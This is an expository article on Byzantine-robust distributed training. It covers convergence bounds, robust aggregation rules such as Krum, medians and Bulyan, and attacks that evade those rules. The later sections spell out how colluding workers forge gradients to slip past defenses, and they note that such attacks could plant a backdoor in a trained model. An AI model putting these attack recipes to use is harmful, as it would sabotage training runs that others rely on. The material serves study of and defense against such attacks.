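# Byzantine-robust distributed training for nonconvex losses

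## Training with workers that may send anything: the problem and the form of a guarantee

Byzantine-robust distributed training is the study of how a group of machines can train one model together when some of them send wrong values. Training means adjusting a model's parameters, a vector x with up to billions of entries, to lower a loss F(x), which measures the model's average error on its training examples. The usual method, gradient descent, computes the gradient ∇F(x), which points in the direction of steepest increase of the loss, and moves x a short way in the opposite direction. Large models need more computation than one machine can supply, so many machines compute gradients on their own shares of the data, and a central machine averages the results. A wrong value may come from a saboteur, a software bug or a chip that miscalculates. The theory covers all these cases by allowing a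 bad machine to send any vector.

Open training runs have made sabotage a practical concern. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe training a 72-billion-parameter language model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments) over ordinary internet links. Participants could join and leave freely, without approval. *Agora* (2026) reports a smaller run, in which 330 contributor nodes, most of them consumer graphics processors, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model for 40 days. That run fits the theory less well because each node held only part of the model, but its organisers also did not know who was contributing.

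### One round of training

The basic algorithm has a server, which keeps x, and n workers, which have access to training data. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, divide the work into synchronous rounds. The server broadcasts x to every worker. Each worker i draws a few examples at random (a mini-batch), computes the gradient of the loss on those examples alone, and sends back the result gᵢ, a noisy estimate of the true gradient. The server then turns the n vectors into a single update ĝ by some fixed function, the aggregation rule, and sets

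x⁺ = x − γĝ,

where the step size γ is a small positive number. The next round starts from x⁺. In ordinary distributed stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the aggregation rule is the plain average, ĝ = (g₁ + … + gₙ)/n.

The hard case in this scheme is a worker that sends a wrong vector on time. A worker that sends nothing is easy to handle, because every honest message arrives by the deadline. Blanchard and colleagues have the server count a missing vector as zero. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) instead has the server remove the silent worker, since only a faulty one could have missed the deadline.

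The field calls such a worker Byzantine, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which compares computers in an unreliable system to generals camped around an enemy city, some of whom are traitors. Lamport first made the generals Albanian, but changed their nationality after a colleague pointed out that Albanians outside Albania might take offence.

All other workers are honest: they follow the protocol. Of the n workers b are Byzantine, and δ = b/n is their fraction.

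### One bad worker controls a plain average

Suppose worker n is Byzantine and wants the server to apply some update u. It sends

gₙ = n·u − (g₁ + … + gₙ₋₁).

An attacker who knows the other workers' vectors can make the average of n vectors equal any vector u by sending nu minus the sum of the others. Suppose nine of ten workers are honest and send (1, 0), and the attacker wants the average to be (−1, 0), so that the model moves up the loss instead of down. The attacker sends (−19, 0), which makes the sum (−10, 0) and the average (−1, 0). Blanchard and colleagues prove that an attacker has the same control over every weighted sum whose weights are all non-zero. Changing the weights therefore doesn't help unless the server can work out which worker's weight should be zero.

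A vector of length 19 among vectors of length 1 is easy to spot, and the natural fix is to limit length. Lidin and colleagues similarly scaled contributions relative to the median length, so that no participant could dominate the average by sending a very long vector. This limits the damage but does not eliminate it, because even if every vector has length at most 1, b Byzantine workers can still shift the average by as much as 2δ at every step, in a direction of their choosing. The inequality derived below is used to assess how much harm a small shift does over many thousands of steps.

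### The standard adversary

The usual assumptions allow for a very powerful attacker. In Blanchard and colleagues' version, the Byzantine workers know the aggregation rule, see the vectors that the honest workers send, and collude. A guarantee that holds against such workers also holds against a failing chip, though it is pessimistic for that case because a failing chip does none of these things. The server is assumed to be trustworthy, but Blanchard and colleagues point out that standard replication techniques could remove this single point of failure.

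The server does not know which workers are Byzantine, but they are assumed to stay the same throughout training. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) allowed up to a given number of machines to fail in each iteration, without requiring the same ones each time. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) showed in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that if the set of Byzantine workers may change from round to round and gradients are noisy, every algorithm is left with some error, however long it runs. The server then cannot use a worker's past behaviour to judge whether to trust it now. The same difficulty arises when a participant reappears under new names or uses many names at once, and they suggest registering everyone in advance.

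An open run has no such register. In Covenant-72B, a validator did part of that job. It applied a participant's update to the model, measured whether the loss went down on a small batch of data, and kept a running ranking from which it picked each round's contributors. It also compared the improvement on the data assigned to a participant with the improvement on other data, to catch participants who copied someone else's work. This takes the run outside the standard setting, in which the server has no data of its own and must rely on the n vectors alone.

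The remaining assumption is b < n/2, which means that the honest workers are a majority. To see why this is necessary, take a model with a single parameter x and let exactly half of the workers be Byzantine. For some number a, one half of the workers sends x − a, the gradient of the loss (x − a)²/2, and the other half sends x + a, the gradient of (x + a)²/2. Either half could be the honest one, and the server receives the same messages in both cases, so it ends at the same point x̂. The squared gradient of the honest loss at x̂ is (x̂ − a)² in one case and (x̂ + a)² in the other. These sum to 2x̂² + 2a², so at least one is a² or more, and a can be as large as the attacker likes.

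Liu and colleagues prove a general version for deterministic algorithms. Randomizing the server does not help in the example above, since the same addition works for expected values. The argument does not apply to a validator with its own data, because a few trustworthy examples on the server would break the tie. For every b below n/2, however, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) prove in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* that several known aggregation rules give a guarantee when combined with a running average on each worker.

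The threshold here differs from the one in the Byzantine generals problem, where Lamport and colleagues showed that agreement by unsigned messages requires more than two-thirds of the generals to be loyal. Those generals have no trusted centre, so a traitor can tell one colleague to attack and another to retreat. A trusted server prevents such conflicting messages by broadcasting the same x to every worker. Liu and colleagues note that without a server, workers that communicate directly can imitate one as long as b < n/3.

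### What a guarantee can ask for

The loss now needs a more careful definition, because the data that a Byzantine worker claims to hold may be worthless or may not exist. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, follow the common practice of defining F as the average loss of the honest workers only:

F(x) = (1/(n − b)) · Σ fᵢ(x), summed over honest i,

where fᵢ is the loss on worker i's data. The server is thus minimising a function that it cannot evaluate, since it does not know which terms belong in the sum. For the moment, let all honest workers draw on the same data, so that every fᵢ equals F. Workers with different data add a difficulty of their own, heterogeneity.

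Two assumptions carry most of the theory. F is L-smooth if its gradient changes at a limited rate:

‖∇F(x) − ∇F(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

Smoothness puts a ceiling on how far the loss can rise above its tangent plane:

F(y) ≤ F(x) + ⟨∇F(x), y − x⟩ + (L/2)‖y − x‖²,

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product. (Strictly speaking, a network built from ReLU units has kinks and violates this.) The other assumption concerns gradient noise. An honest worker's estimate is right on average, E[gᵢ] = ∇F(x), and its variance has a bound, E‖gᵢ − ∇F(x)‖² ≤ σ². A larger mini-batch lowers σ² in proportion to its size. Averaging over n honest workers with independent noise lowers the variance to σ²/n, and this is the benefit of the plain average that a robust rule should try to keep.

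If F were convex, the goal would be to find its global minimum. The loss of a neural network is nonconvex, with many local minima and saddle points, and Farhadkhani and colleagues observe that finding the global minimum of such a function may be NP-hard. Theorists therefore settle for stationarity, which requires an output x̂ whose expected squared gradient norm, E‖∇F(x̂)‖², is at most some small ε. Gradient descent uses only the local slope, so it naturally stops where the slope is zero.

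### One step with a wrong gradient

Nearly every guarantee in the field rests on a short calculation about a single step with an inexact gradient. Put y = x⁺ = x − γĝ into the smoothness inequality:

F(x⁺) ≤ F(x) − γ⟨∇F(x), ĝ⟩ + (Lγ²/2)‖ĝ‖².

For any two vectors p and q, −⟨p, q⟩ = ½‖p − q‖² − ½‖p‖² − ½‖q‖². With p = ∇F(x) and q = ĝ this gives

F(x⁺) ≤ F(x) − (γ/2)‖∇F(x)‖² + (γ/2)‖ĝ − ∇F(x)‖² − (γ/2)(1 − γL)‖ĝ‖².

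If γ is at most 1/L, the last term is zero or negative and can go:

F(x⁺) ≤ F(x) − (γ/2)‖∇F(x)‖² + (γ/2)‖ĝ − ∇F(x)‖².

*A Short Note of PAGE* (Li, 2021) uses the version with the extra term for an algorithm that doesn't involve Byzantine workers. This works because the derivation assumes nothing about ĝ, which could be an average, a median or a vector made up by an attacker. The loss is guaranteed to fall whenever the error ĝ − ∇F(x) is shorter than the gradient ∇F(x), but it may not fall if the error is longer.

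Now add up the inequality over T steps, from x₀ to x_T. The intermediate losses cancel, and F(x_T) cannot be lower than F*, the greatest lower bound of F. Rearranging,

(1/T) Σ ‖∇F(x_t)‖² ≤ 2(F(x₀) − F*)/(γT) + (1/T) Σ ‖ĝ_t − ∇F(x_t)‖²,

with both sums running from t = 0 to T − 1. The left side is an average over all the points that training visited, so the server can output one of them at random and have the bound hold in expectation. The best of them would do at least as well, but the server has no way to tell which one that is.

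The first term on the right shrinks as training goes on, but the second need not. If F(x₀) − F* = 10, γ = 0.1 and the error has length 0.1 at every step, the first term is 200/T, which is 0.01 after 20,000 steps and 0.0001 after two million, while the second stays at 0.1² = 0.01. This second term is the error floor, and more steps generally will not lower it. *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (Ajalloeian and Stich, 2020) shows that the floor is not caused by a loose proof. If the error is the same vector e at every step, descent stops where ∇F(x) = −e, because the update there is zero, and the squared gradient norm at that point is exactly ‖e‖².

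Ordinary gradient noise also makes ĝ differ from ∇F(x), and on the bound above it would leave a floor of its own even with every worker honest. A finer calculation removes it. Split the error into its average over the random draws, e, and the remaining fluctuation, with variance s². The fluctuation drops out of the inner product on average and survives only in the term with γ². The summed bound, as Ajalloeian and Stich derive it, becomes

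2(F(x₀) − F*)/(γT) + γLs² + the average of ‖e‖².

A step size proportional to 1/√T makes the first two terms shrink at the rate 1/√T but does not reduce the third. Byzantine workers can contribute to the third term because they choose their vectors knowing the honest ones, so their errors need not cancel. Ruan and colleagues find the same division for robust aggregation rules. In their bound, the noise of the honest average is multiplied by γ and divided by the number of honest workers, while part of the error that the aggregation rule adds has neither factor.

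An error bounded in proportion to the gradient does less harm. Ajalloeian and Stich show that if ‖e‖² is at most m‖∇F(x)‖² with m below 1, the error slows training but leaves no floor. If the error is half as long as the gradient, then m = 1/4 and the first term is multiplied by 1/(1 − m) = 4/3.

Designing a robust method therefore reduces to keeping ĝ close to ∇F(x) when b of the n vectors are arbitrary. Krum, the medians and later rules are designed to do this.

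A guarantee that the gradient falls to some floor can still be weak. Ajalloeian and Stich give the example of a loss equal to |x| except for a rounded bottom. If x starts to the right of 1, where the slope is 1, and the gradient error is −2 at every step, then ĝ = −1 and x moves right forever. The squared gradient stays at 1, below the floor of 4 that the bound allows, while the loss grows without limit. Even when the gradient error is zero, a stationary point may be a saddle point rather than a minimum, and it may have a high error on test examples.

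## The first robust averaging rules, 2017–2018

In 2017 and 2018 researchers proposed Krum, the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and Bulyan as replacements for the plain average. Later papers still use these rules as baselines. In a small example for comparing them, seven workers each send one number. Five are honest and send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, which have a mean of 1.02. The other two are Byzantine and both send 100. The plain average of all seven numbers is 29.3.

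### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues show that two colluding workers can defeat the obvious rule of picking the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. The rule always picks the vector nearest to the overall average, so one Byzantine worker can drag the average far away while the other sends a vector equal to it. On the seven numbers, the rule gives 1.4, which is tolerable. If the two Byzantine workers instead send 594.9 and 100, the average of all seven numbers is 100, and the rule picks 100.

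Krum avoids this by ignoring distant vectors. For each vector, the server computes the squared distances to all the others and adds up the n − b − 2 smallest to get a score. The vector with the lowest score becomes the update. In the example n − b − 2 is 3, and the honest values 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4 get scores of 0.29, 0.09, 0.11, 0.14 and 0.50. Each value of 100 gets a score of about 19,500, because its three nearest vectors are the other 100 and two honest values. Krum therefore returns 0.9.

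The server could instead search for the most compact group of n − b vectors, but the number of groups grows exponentially. Krum takes on the order of n²(d + log n) operations, where d is the number of parameters.

Krum can still select a Byzantine vector, so the proof has to show that this does little harm. An honest vector's score leaves out the b + 1 vectors farthest from it. Only b workers are Byzantine, so at least one of the vectors left out is honest, and every vector counted in the score is at least as close as that one. Distances between honest vectors therefore bound every honest score. Krum selects a Byzantine vector only if its score is no higher than any honest vector's. If 2b + 2 < n, at least one of the neighbours in that score is honest, so the selected vector must lie fairly close to honest vectors.

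"Fairly close" has a formula. Averaged over the honest workers' random draws, Krum's output lies within ησ of the true gradient, where

η² = 2(n − b + [b(n − b − 2) + b²(n − b − 1)]/(n − 2b − 2)).

If ησ is smaller than ‖∇F(x)‖, the update points downhill on average. For seven workers, two of them Byzantine, η is about 7.3. The honest values in the example have a standard deviation of about 0.26, so ησ is about 1.9, which is larger than the gradient of about 1. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the example, even though Krum's output there was good. Mini-batches four times as large would bring the example within the guarantee, but once the gradient had fallen to 0.1, they would have to be about 360 times their original size. Adding workers doesn't help, because if b is a fixed fraction of n, η grows roughly in proportion to n, whereas the error of a plain average of honest vectors shrinks.

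For nonconvex losses, Blanchard and colleagues prove that the gradient converges to zero with probability one. They assume that honest vectors are independent draws from the same distribution, that F has three continuous derivatives, that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and that, far from the origin, the gradient points roughly outward. They also assume that ησ stays below the gradient norm everywhere. This cannot hold near a stationary point unless the noise also vanishes there, so they interpret their result as showing that training reaches an "almost flat" region where ‖∇F(x)‖ ≤ ησ. This corresponds to an error floor of η²σ² on the squared gradient norm, or 54σ² with seven workers. The result does not bound the number of steps needed to reach that region. In the conference version, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), they argue that Krum was the first provably Byzantine-resilient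 algorithm for distributed SGD.

Krum uses a single vector, so it also discards most of the honest workers' gradients. Blanchard and colleagues suggested running it m times, removing the chosen vector each time, and averaging the m chosen vectors. They left open whether the server could instead average the m vectors with the best scores from a single run, which takes less computation. People often use this version, called Multi-Krum, in practice, and Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof that it is robust in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. Farhadkhani and colleagues had already proved this for a slightly different version, in which each score leaves out b vectors instead of b + 1. This change also raises the number of Byzantine workers that the rule tolerates from just under (n − 2)/2 to just under n/2.

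### The geometric median

The median of a list of numbers minimises the sum of distances to them. The geometric median extends this definition to vectors: for g₁, …, gₙ, it is the point v that minimises ‖v − g₁‖ + … + ‖v − gₙ‖. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances. Squaring makes the mean fragile because a vector's pull on it grows with distance, whereas every vector pulls on the geometric median with equal strength. For the seven numbers, the geometric median is the ordinary median, 1.1.

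In *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Chen, Su and Xu have the server divide the workers into K groups of equal size, average the gradients within each group and take the geometric median of the K averages. Larger groups have less noisy averages, but one Byzantine worker can spoil its group's average, so K must be more than 2b. The rule is the plain average when K = 1 and the plain geometric median when K = n. In the seven-worker example, K must be at least 5 and must divide 7, so K = 7 is the only option.

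The robustness comes from a geometric fact. If at most a fraction a of the points lies outside a ball of radius r, the geometric median lies within

2(1 − a)/(1 − 2a) · r

of the ball's centre. That is 3r if a quarter of the points are bad and 11r if 45% are. The number of dimensions does not appear. Computing the geometric median exactly may be too slow, so the server approximates it, after first discarding group averages of excessive length. The whole step takes on the order of nd + bd log³N operations, where N is the total number of training examples. This grows only linearly with the number of workers, while Krum's cost grows quadratically.

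Chen, Su and Xu proved that the parameters come within about √(db/N) of the best ones after O(log N) rounds. Without failures, the best possible error is about √(d/N), so b = 100 Byzantine workers make the error bound ten times larger. Chen, Su and Xu suspected that a better analysis or algorithm might remove the extra factor of √b.

But they prove all of this only for strongly convex losses, which curve upward in every direction and have a single minimum. They also assume sub-exponential gradients, so the probability of an extreme value falls at least exponentially with its size. Their bound on the gradient error grows with the distance from the minimum, so it does not apply directly to a neural network's loss, which has many minima.

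### Medians and trimmed means of single coordinates

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) also proposed, in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, that the server treat each of the d coordinates separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median of the n values in each coordinate. The trimmed mean discards a fraction β of the values at each end and averages the rest. Because β must be at least δ, the trimmed mean requires an estimate of how many workers are Byzantine, which the median does not need.

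The median of the seven numbers is 1.1. Discarding the two lowest and two highest leaves 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, with a mean of about 1.17. This trimmed mean is above the honest mean of 1.02 because the trimming removed the two lowest honest values as well as both values of 100. An attacker can therefore influence which honest values are kept even when all of its own are discarded.

Yin and colleagues ask how accurate such rules can be when data are limited. In their setting each worker holds k examples from a common distribution and computes its gradient on all of them in every round. F is the expected loss on a fresh example. For smooth nonconvex losses, leaving out constants, logarithms and the dimension, the gradient norm falls to about

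δ/√k + 1/√(nk) + 1/k

with the median, and to the same expression without 1/k with the trimmed mean. The factor 1/√k is the typical error of one worker's gradient. Byzantine workers can shift the result by about a fraction δ of that error, which gives the first term. The second term is the error that would remain with nk honest examples and no attack. The third exists because a median differs from a mean when the distribution is lopsided. Averages over more examples are less lopsided, so this term shrinks quickly as k grows.

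With 100 workers, 10% of them Byzantine, and 10,000 examples per worker, the three terms are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.0001, so using the median adds almost no error. With one example per worker, they are 0.1, 0.1 and 1, and the third term, which comes from lopsidedness, dominates. Yin and colleagues also prove that for strongly convex losses, no algorithm can improve on the first two terms by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

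The nonconvex theorem follows from the one-step inequality in the previous section. Suppose that the aggregate's error ‖ĝ − ∇F(x)‖ is at most Δ at every point. With step size 1/L and T = 2L(F(x₀) − F*)/Δ² steps, the term that depends on the starting loss and the error floor both equal Δ². The average squared gradient norm is then at most 2Δ², so at least one iterate has a gradient norm of at most √2 Δ. Most of the proof shows that Δ is small at all points at once, which is necessary because the workers reuse the same data in every round and the attackers know those data. The proof requires gradients with bounded variance and bounded skewness (a measure of lopsidedness based on third powers) for the median, and sub-exponential gradients, a stronger condition, for the trimmed mean.

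A further condition on the median makes the theorem hard to apply to neural networks. Yin and colleagues require

δ + √(d · log(…)/(n(1 − δ))) + (a skewness term) < 1/2.

The square root alone has to be below 1/2, so there must be more than four times as many honest workers as parameters, and the logarithm raises the number further. A model with a million parameters would need over four million workers. The trimmed-mean theorem has no such condition, but its error bound is proportional to d. In *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), Yin, Chen and colleagues write out the dependence on dimension:

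| Method | Effect of Byzantine workers | Sampling error | Lopsidedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | δ√d/√k | d/√(nk) | √d/k |
| Trimmed mean | δd/√k | d/√(nk) | none |
| Iterative filtering | √δ/√k | √d/√(nk) | none |
| Limit for any algorithm | δ/√k | √d/√(nk) | none |

Iterative filtering repeatedly removes outliers along the direction in which the vectors are most spread out. Its Byzantine term does not grow with d, but Karimireddy and colleagues point out that estimators of this kind take time quadratic in d, which is far too slow for a large network. Tighter proofs could not fully close the gap between the coordinate-wise rules and the best possible ones. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), if the gradients are assumed only to have a bounded covariance matrix, coordinate-wise rules must suffer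 an error of order √(δd), while better estimators achieve √δ.

According to the same saddle-point paper, Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean had guarantees for nonconvex losses, but the geometric median did not. These guarantees concern only the size of the gradient. Yin and colleagues show that an attacker can exploit this near a saddle point, where the true gradient is so small that an error of size Δ can cancel it and hold the model there, as if it had found a minimum. Their remedy, ByzantinePGD, repeatedly moves x by a random amount and checks whether descent then carries it far away. It provably escapes such traps but still ends with a gradient of about Δ. They also prove that no algorithm limited to gradients with errors of up to Δ can guarantee less than Δ/2.

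The coordinate-wise rules did well in an experiment with a mild attack. Yin and colleagues trained a logistic regression on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, with 40 workers. Two of the workers computed their gradients on wrong labels, with 0 changed to 9, 1 to 8 and so on. The attack lowered the test accuracy of plain averaging from 88.0% to 76.8%, while the median reached 87.2% under attack and the trimmed mean 86.9%. These Byzantine workers sent moderate values and did not adapt to the rule, so the test is weak evidence of how the rules would perform against the adversary in the theorems.

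### Errors hidden in one coordinate

Krum compares vectors by their distance, so when they have many coordinates it can miss a large error in one of them. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault pointed this out in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018). Suppose a gradient has a million coordinates, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1. Any two honest vectors are then about √2,000,000 ≈ 1,414 apart. A Byzantine worker takes the average of the honest vectors and adds 900 to one coordinate. The squared distance from this forged vector to each honest vector is at most about 1,000,000 + 900², so the distance is at most about 1,345. The forged vector is closer to the honest vectors than they are to one another, so Krum selects it, and one parameter receives an update that is wrong by 900 standard deviations.

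Krum's guarantee still holds here because it limits only the total error, and the forged vector's total is 900, less than the roughly 1,000 of a typical honest vector. But honest noise is spread over a million coordinates and changes direction at every step, so most of it cancels over time, while the attacker can repeatedly put the whole error into the same coordinate. El Mhamdi and colleagues argue that on a nonconvex loss this can steer training to a poor model even though the algorithm converges. In general, the error that a distance-based rule lets through in one coordinate grows like √d.

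Krum has another weakness because it returns one of the vectors it received. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) considers corruption that affects different coordinates at different workers. Every vector may then contain a bad entry, and any rule that returns one of these vectors also returns its bad entry. A coordinate-wise median can still work, because most of the values in each coordinate are good.

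A coordinate-wise median would also stop the attack with 900, but it allows small errors in every coordinate at once. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations in each of a million coordinates adds up to an error vector of length 100 standard deviations.

Bulyan combines the two approaches. The server first runs Krum repeatedly, removing each selected vector before the next run, until it has selected n − 2b vectors. Then, in each coordinate, it averages the n − 4b selected values closest to their median. Krum may select a vector with an extreme entry, but the averaging step excludes that entry because it is far from the median. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this reduces the possible error in one coordinate to the order of σ/√d. In the example with a million coordinates, σ is 1,000, so the error an attacker can cause in one coordinate falls from about 900 to about 1.

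Bulyan tolerates fewer Byzantine workers than Krum. Up to b of the selected vectors may be Byzantine, and the second step has to leave enough honest values around the median, so Bulyan requires n ≥ 4b + 3. Out of 100 workers, it tolerates 24 Byzantine ones, compared with 48 for Krum. With two Byzantine workers, as in the first example, Bulyan would need eleven workers in total instead of seven. It takes about as much computation as Krum, on the order of n²d, since the server can reuse the distances between vectors.

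In tests on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Bulyan withstood the one-coordinate attack that defeated the earlier rules, though it converged more slowly when batches were small. It remained vulnerable to small errors spread over many coordinates, which *A Little Is Enough* (2019) used to get past both of its steps.

### Failures with every worker honest

All of these rules limit the influence of unusual vectors, which is reasonable if honest gradients cluster around their mean. When they don't, several of the rules can fail even without an attacker, as Karimireddy and colleagues showed in 2021.

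In one simple example, an odd number of workers each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, and with many workers the plain average comes close to it. Krum, the median and Bulyan return either +1 or −1, no matter how many workers there are. The sign is random, so the errors cancel over many steps, and training can still succeed if the steps are small enough. But the rules lose all the benefit of having many workers in this example, because the aggregate is as noisy as a single gradient.

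Skewed gradient noise can bias the median. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of values x ≥ 1 with probability density 3/x⁴, most of which are near 1 while a few are very large. The mean is 1.5 and the variance 0.75, but the median is the cube root of 2, about 1.26. With such noise, the median is too low by 0.24 at every step, which leaves a floor of 0.24², or about 0.058, on the squared error, however many workers there are. The theorem of Yin and colleagues does not cover this example because it requires bounded skewness, and the density has no finite third moment. The example does satisfy the usual assumption of bounded variance, under which ordinary SGD converges. Karimireddy and colleagues also prove that even on some convex problems, SGD converges to the optimum with plain averaging but not with the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median or Krum, for any number of workers.

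To test whether this matters for real data, they made MNIST unbalanced, so that each class of digits had half as many examples as the one before. They shuffled the examples and divided them among 16 honest workers, each computing its gradient on one example at a time. In a typical round, about eight workers drew the most common class, four drew the next, and the remaining four drew from the other eight classes. Gradients from the same class resemble one another, so the rare classes look like outliers. The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum all stopped at about 75% accuracy because the models had learned only the two most common classes, which make up 75% of the data.

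The trimmed mean and centered clipping, a newer rule that limits how far any one vector can pull the update, did not hit this ceiling. The trimmed mean's success may mean little, however. According to the listed settings, it trimmed a fraction δ from each end, and with no attackers δ is zero, which makes it the same as the plain average.

The unbalanced test used the smallest possible batch, where the 1/k term in Yin and colleagues' rate for the median is largest. With larger batches, each worker's gradient averages over several classes, so honest workers' gradients are more alike. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore think the median and Krum may be good enough for standard image recognition with large batches, where the noise is nearly Gaussian. They advise caution with small batches, unbalanced data and language tasks, where extreme gradients are more common.

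## Attacks that hide small errors in gradient noise, 2019 onward

In 2019 *A Little Is Enough* showed that an attacker can damage training with vectors close to the honest ones. A few colluding workers add a small error to every coordinate in the same direction at every step, so the errors build up instead of mostly canceling as random errors do. Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan accept these vectors as normal because they were designed on the assumption that a damaging vector must be far from the honest ones. That assumption had seemed safe because SGD tolerates small errors and can even benefit from a little random noise.

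### Shifting every coordinate by z standard deviations

For each coordinate, the attackers estimate the mean m and standard deviation s of the honest workers' values. They all send m + zs, with z small enough that some honest values are further from m.

Suppose the server uses the coordinate-wise median and 24 of its 50 workers are corrupted. A majority is 26, so the attackers need two honest values in addition to their own 24. *A Little Is Enough* sets z to 1.75, the value below which 48/50 = 0.96 of a standard normal distribution lies, and every corrupted worker sends m + 1.75s. If two honest values are above m + 1.75s and the other 24 are below it, the forged values fill the middle and the median is exactly m + 1.75s.

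The fraction 48/50 is slightly off, because only values from the 26 honest workers can lie beyond the forged ones, and on average only one of those 26 exceeds 1.75 standard deviations. A NeurIPS reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* counted only honest workers, which changes the fraction to 24/26 and gives z ≈ 1.43. The correction matters little in practice, because if too few honest values lie beyond the forged ones, the median is one of the largest honest values, which is also far from the mean.

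Krum also fails to reject these vectors. In the earlier example with a million coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, honest vectors are about 1,414 apart. A vector that exceeds the mean by z in every coordinate is about 1,000√(1 + z²) from each honest vector, which is less than 1,414 whenever z is below 1. The forged vectors are also identical, which gives each one several neighbours at distance zero and lowers its score further, so Krum can select them even when z is somewhat above 1.

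The attackers can estimate m and s without seeing the honest vectors, by computing honest gradients on their own data, which come from the same distribution as everyone else's. Another reviewer asked how many attackers this takes, and whether those in the experiments had been limited to their own data. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, later tested the attack with ten attackers among 50 workers. Against the median, it lowered accuracy by 20.7 percentage points when the attackers saw all honest gradients and by 19.7 when they had only their own.

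### Why plain averaging did best

*A Little Is Enough* reports experiments with 51 workers and two small networks, one with about 80,000 parameters for MNIST and one with about a million for CIFAR-10. Without an attack, the networks reached 96.1% and 59.6% accuracy. To find how large a shift does harm, the first experiment shifted the vectors of all 51 workers and averaged them. A shift of one standard deviation lowered accuracy to 82.4% on MNIST and 20.9% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. Honest workers disagree more on CIFAR-10 because it is the harder task, so one standard deviation is a larger error there.

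They then corrupted about 20% of the workers, with z = 1, on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by 66% with Krum, 52% with Bulyan, 45% with the trimmed mean and 28% with plain averaging. These must be relative drops, since a model with 59.6% accuracy cannot lose 66 points. The table converts them to accuracies and shows how many values each rule averages if ten workers are corrupted. (The trimmed mean here was a variant that averages the n − 2b values nearest the median.)

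| Rule | Relative drop | Accuracy left | Values averaged | Forged values among them, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | about 43% | 51 | 10 |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | about 33% | 31 | 10 |
| Bulyan | 52% | about 29% | 11 | 10 |
| Krum | 66% | about 20% | 1 | 1 |

The rules that discard the most values did worst. They remove honest values and leave the forged ones, so the attackers' share of the result grows. Plain averaging keeps every value, which dilutes a shift of one standard deviation to about 0.2 standard deviations. Krum's 20% is close to the 20.9% measured with every worker shifted, as one would expect if Krum picked a forged vector in nearly every round. Even with 5% of the workers corrupted, accuracy with Krum fell by 33%.

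A server still can't go back to plain averaging, because a single worker can control the average. Attackers could use one worker for this and the others for the hidden attack. They could also use small errors hidden in the gradient noise to plant a backdoor, which makes the trained model misbehave only when a chosen pattern appears in its input.

The attack needs honest gradients to vary enough for a harmful shift to fit inside their spread. Its effect also depends on the task. When Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried it against Krum on Purchase, a dataset of customer transactions, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 77.9%, apparently because the small errors acted as regularization. The attack also did not defeat every defense that existed in 2019, although *A Little Is Enough* claimed it did. One of the paper's reviewers pointed to DRACO, a 2018 method in which workers compute gradients redundantly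 so that the server can correct wrong ones. DRACO makes no assumption about what an attacker sends. The reviewer also found the experiments too small to validate the attack.

### Turning the update against the gradient

*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) describes inner-product manipulation, an attack that makes the inner product of the aggregate ĝ and the true gradient negative, so that a small descent step raises the loss. Krum and the median only keep ĝ within some distance of the true gradient. Near a stationary point, where the gradient is small, ĝ can stay within that distance and still point the opposite way.

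In their smallest example, three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1, which has the wrong sign. The attackers' values are extreme, but the median came from an honest worker, so checking only the median would not reveal the attack.

Their theorem covers the case where honest workers have a majority of one. If each coordinate has a standard deviation of at least s, the attackers can make the expected inner product negative once every coordinate of the gradient is smaller than

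s/√(n − b − 1).

In the proof, the attackers place all their values beyond the honest ones, in the direction opposite to the gradient. The median is then the most extreme honest value on that side, which is on average at least s/√(n − b − 1) away from the honest mean. With 25 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, the threshold is about 0.29s. Larger mini-batches lower the threshold, but if there is any noise and training converges, the gradient will eventually fall below it.

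The attackers defeat Krum by sending −εv̄, where v̄ is the honest mean and ε is small. Suppose six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three attackers all send −0.1. Krum scores each value by summing its four smallest squared distances to the other values, then returns the value with the lowest score. The four values nearest to a forged value are the two other forged values, at distance zero, and the honest values 0 and 0.02, so its score is 0.0244. The lowest honest score is 0.0304, for the value 0. Krum therefore returns −0.1, although the honest mean is about 0.22.

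The corresponding theorem requires more than 2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2 honest workers, which is 52 for ε = 0.5 and 884 for ε = 0.1, and assumes that honest vectors lie fairly close to their mean. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the attack succeeded with far fewer workers in practice.

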